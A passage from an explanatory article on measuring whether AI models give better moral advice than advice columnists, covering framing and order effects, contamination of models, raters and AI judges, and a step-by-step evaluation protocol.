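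The effect was no smaller among philosophers, including those who reported familiarity, expertise or stable opinions. Asking participants to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds didn't reduce it either. The wording of another dilemma had an even larger effect. When the researchers described the options by how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose a gamble over a certain outcome, compared with 32% when they described equivalent options by how many would be saved.

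Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found a possible advantage for experts. In one of their five scenarios, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Whether the wording mentioned the swimmers' rescue or the fisherman's death significantly affected lay people's judgments, but not those of expert moral philosophers. But over all five scenarios, the difference between the groups was not significant. In reply to a comment, the researchers acknowledged that the shark result would also lose significance if they corrected for testing several effects. In July 2026, Bauer announced in *Survey* that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were looking for participants for a new study of philosophers' intuitions.

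A famous dilemma is a poor test of both philosophers and models, because either may be recalling an old answer. Researchers also need to know how often people change their verdicts on a rewritten dilemma before they interpret a model's change. The 21-point order effect means that at least about a fifth of participants would have compared the two actions differently if they had read them in the other order.

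Even new dilemmas may be familiar to philosophers. Rini argues that a case designed to test a known moral distinction has to share the structure of the standard examples, so a trained philosopher will probably recognise it. This resembles soft contamination in a model. Ordinary letters asking for advice may be less vulnerable, since their writers aren't trying to isolate a philosophical distinction.

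### Contaminated raters, human answers and judges

Raters may have read the column too. In a blind comparison, someone who remembers Appiah's reply knows which text is his. Suppose the model wins 53.7% of comparisons among raters who don't know the column, and a tenth of the raters recognise his reply. If those raters always choose his reply, the model's overall win rate falls to 48.3%. If they instead choose the model 46.8% of the time, as participants who knew the sources did in Meincke and colleagues' larger study, it falls only to 53.0%. Researchers can ask raters afterwards whether they recognised the letter or either reply, then report the results without those who did.

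Raters may also hand the work to a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports results from the same short survey on two recruitment platforms. Detection checks flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for using language models. The Prolific sample was small, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

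Other estimates measure different things. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-generated responses. The real number may be higher, because the most common clue was an AI-like writing style, which careful prompting can hide. About six of the 44 kept the suspicious responses without treating them differently. Kilov and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that 30% to 90% of responses from online platforms may be compromised by AI use or other kinds of fraud. They also cite a study in which up to 45% of submissions involved AI.

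Even the lowest of these figures could affect a close result. If 8% of participants let a chatbot choose, it always picked the AI's reply, and the rest were evenly split, the AI's win rate would be 54%. Rejecting very fast answers wouldn't catch all of these participants, because someone who pastes two long replies into a chatbot can easily take more than the 20 seconds that Meincke and colleagues required.

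AI text among the human answers pulls the win rate towards 50%, just as reciting the columnist's reply does. If 45% of the supposedly human answers are AI text as good as the model's own, a model that wins 70% of comparisons with genuine human answers will win only 61% overall, and researchers would underestimate its lead over people. If they scored similarity to the reference answer instead, AI text in that answer could make the model look more like an expert than it is.

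Experts may also draft or polish their answers with AI. Replies written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 largely avoid this problem, but newer models are more likely to have trained on them than on recent replies. Researchers who commission new answers can ask experts to write without AI and save their drafts, or have them write under supervision.

An AI judge trained on Appiah's column can introduce both kinds of error. It may favour his reply because the text is familiar, or give a model credit for repeating his points. Researchers should therefore compare the letters' dates with the judge's training cutoff too. Even a judge that hasn't trained on the column poses what Kilov and colleagues call a bootstrapping problem, because researchers have to assume that the judge has the moral ability they are trying to measure.

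Adding a second judge helps only partly. The two judges that Henselmans and colleagues used agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a model had failed. But the failure rate was only 18.2%, and two judges that flagged cases at random at that rate would have agreed about 70% of the time. Judges from different companies may also have trained on the same columns and share the same bias.

### A protocol

The following steps are for a comparison between a model and columnists, but most of them also apply to forum verdicts and commissioned answers.

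1. Fix the claim before choosing the letters, and write down the exact question for the raters. Meincke and colleagues asked one group whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI, but asked the others which of two replies was more useful. They acknowledge that this change may explain part of the increase in choices of AI after participants read the advice. Fixing the claim costs little more than planning time, and it protects all three claims.

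2. Date everything. Record when each letter, reply and known retelling appeared, and compare those dates with the release dates of the exact versions of the model and any AI judge. This protects the transfer and reasoning claims. The main cost is waiting for new letters. A weekly column takes just over a year to print 55 letters, while ten weekly columns need about six weeks.

3. Turn off web search, and keep the logs to show that it was off. This protects the transfer and reasoning claims, but the results may not apply to a chatbot that people normally use with search on. To test that product, researchers need unpublished letters or must block the relevant pages.

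4. Include seen and unseen letters of similar difficulty. For a model with closed training data, the older group is only "possibly seen". This step protects the transfer claim by showing whether the model's lead shrinks on unseen letters, and it is expensive. Suppose win rates vary between letters with a standard deviation of 15 points, about what Meincke and colleagues' data imply, and 20 people judge each letter. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap then requires about 55 letters per group, or 2,200 judgments in all. At five letters each, that means 440 participants. At the $15 that online participants received in the Wharton pilot, they would cost $6,600 before platform fees. The same number of experts, at the pilot's rate of $250, would cost $110,000.

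5. Run recall tests on the older letters, and rewrite letters from both groups for invariance and directional tests. Recall tests protect the transfer claim by identifying some memorised letters. Rewriting mainly protects the reasoning claim, because it can show whether the advice follows the facts. The model queries are cheap compared with the human work. With two rewrites of each of 110 letters, and two people spending 15 minutes on each rewrite, checking alone takes 110 hours. People should also judge a sample of the rewrites.

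6. Hide the sources, match the replies for length, and randomise the order of both the letters and the replies. This protects the preference claim from raters' attitudes to AI and from the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. It does not separate good advice from good writing, which Meincke and colleagues name as a limitation of their own study. An editor could put both replies into the same plain style, but this takes time and may remove something that made one reply better. A strict word limit has the same drawback.

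7. Report results by exposure. Give separate win rates for letters published after the model's release, older letters with no sign of memorisation, and letters that the model could partly recite. Also report the results with and without raters who knew the column. This protects the transfer claim, and readers can reinterpret the figures if they later learn more about the training data. The cost is less certainty about each figure. With 55 letters in a group, the margin of error on its win rate is about ±5 points. Results for individual letters are useful too. In Meincke and colleagues' larger study, reading the advice made participants more willing to choose the AI on average, but less willing for four of the 20 letters. In those cases, Appiah had given clear directions and GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

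8. Keep some letters and their human answers private for testing later models. This protects future transfer claims. Researchers have to obtain consent and pay experts to answer, and other researchers can't check items they can't see. An independent group could hold the private set and run the tests, but the provider of a closed model would still receive the letters, so the group should replace them from time to time.
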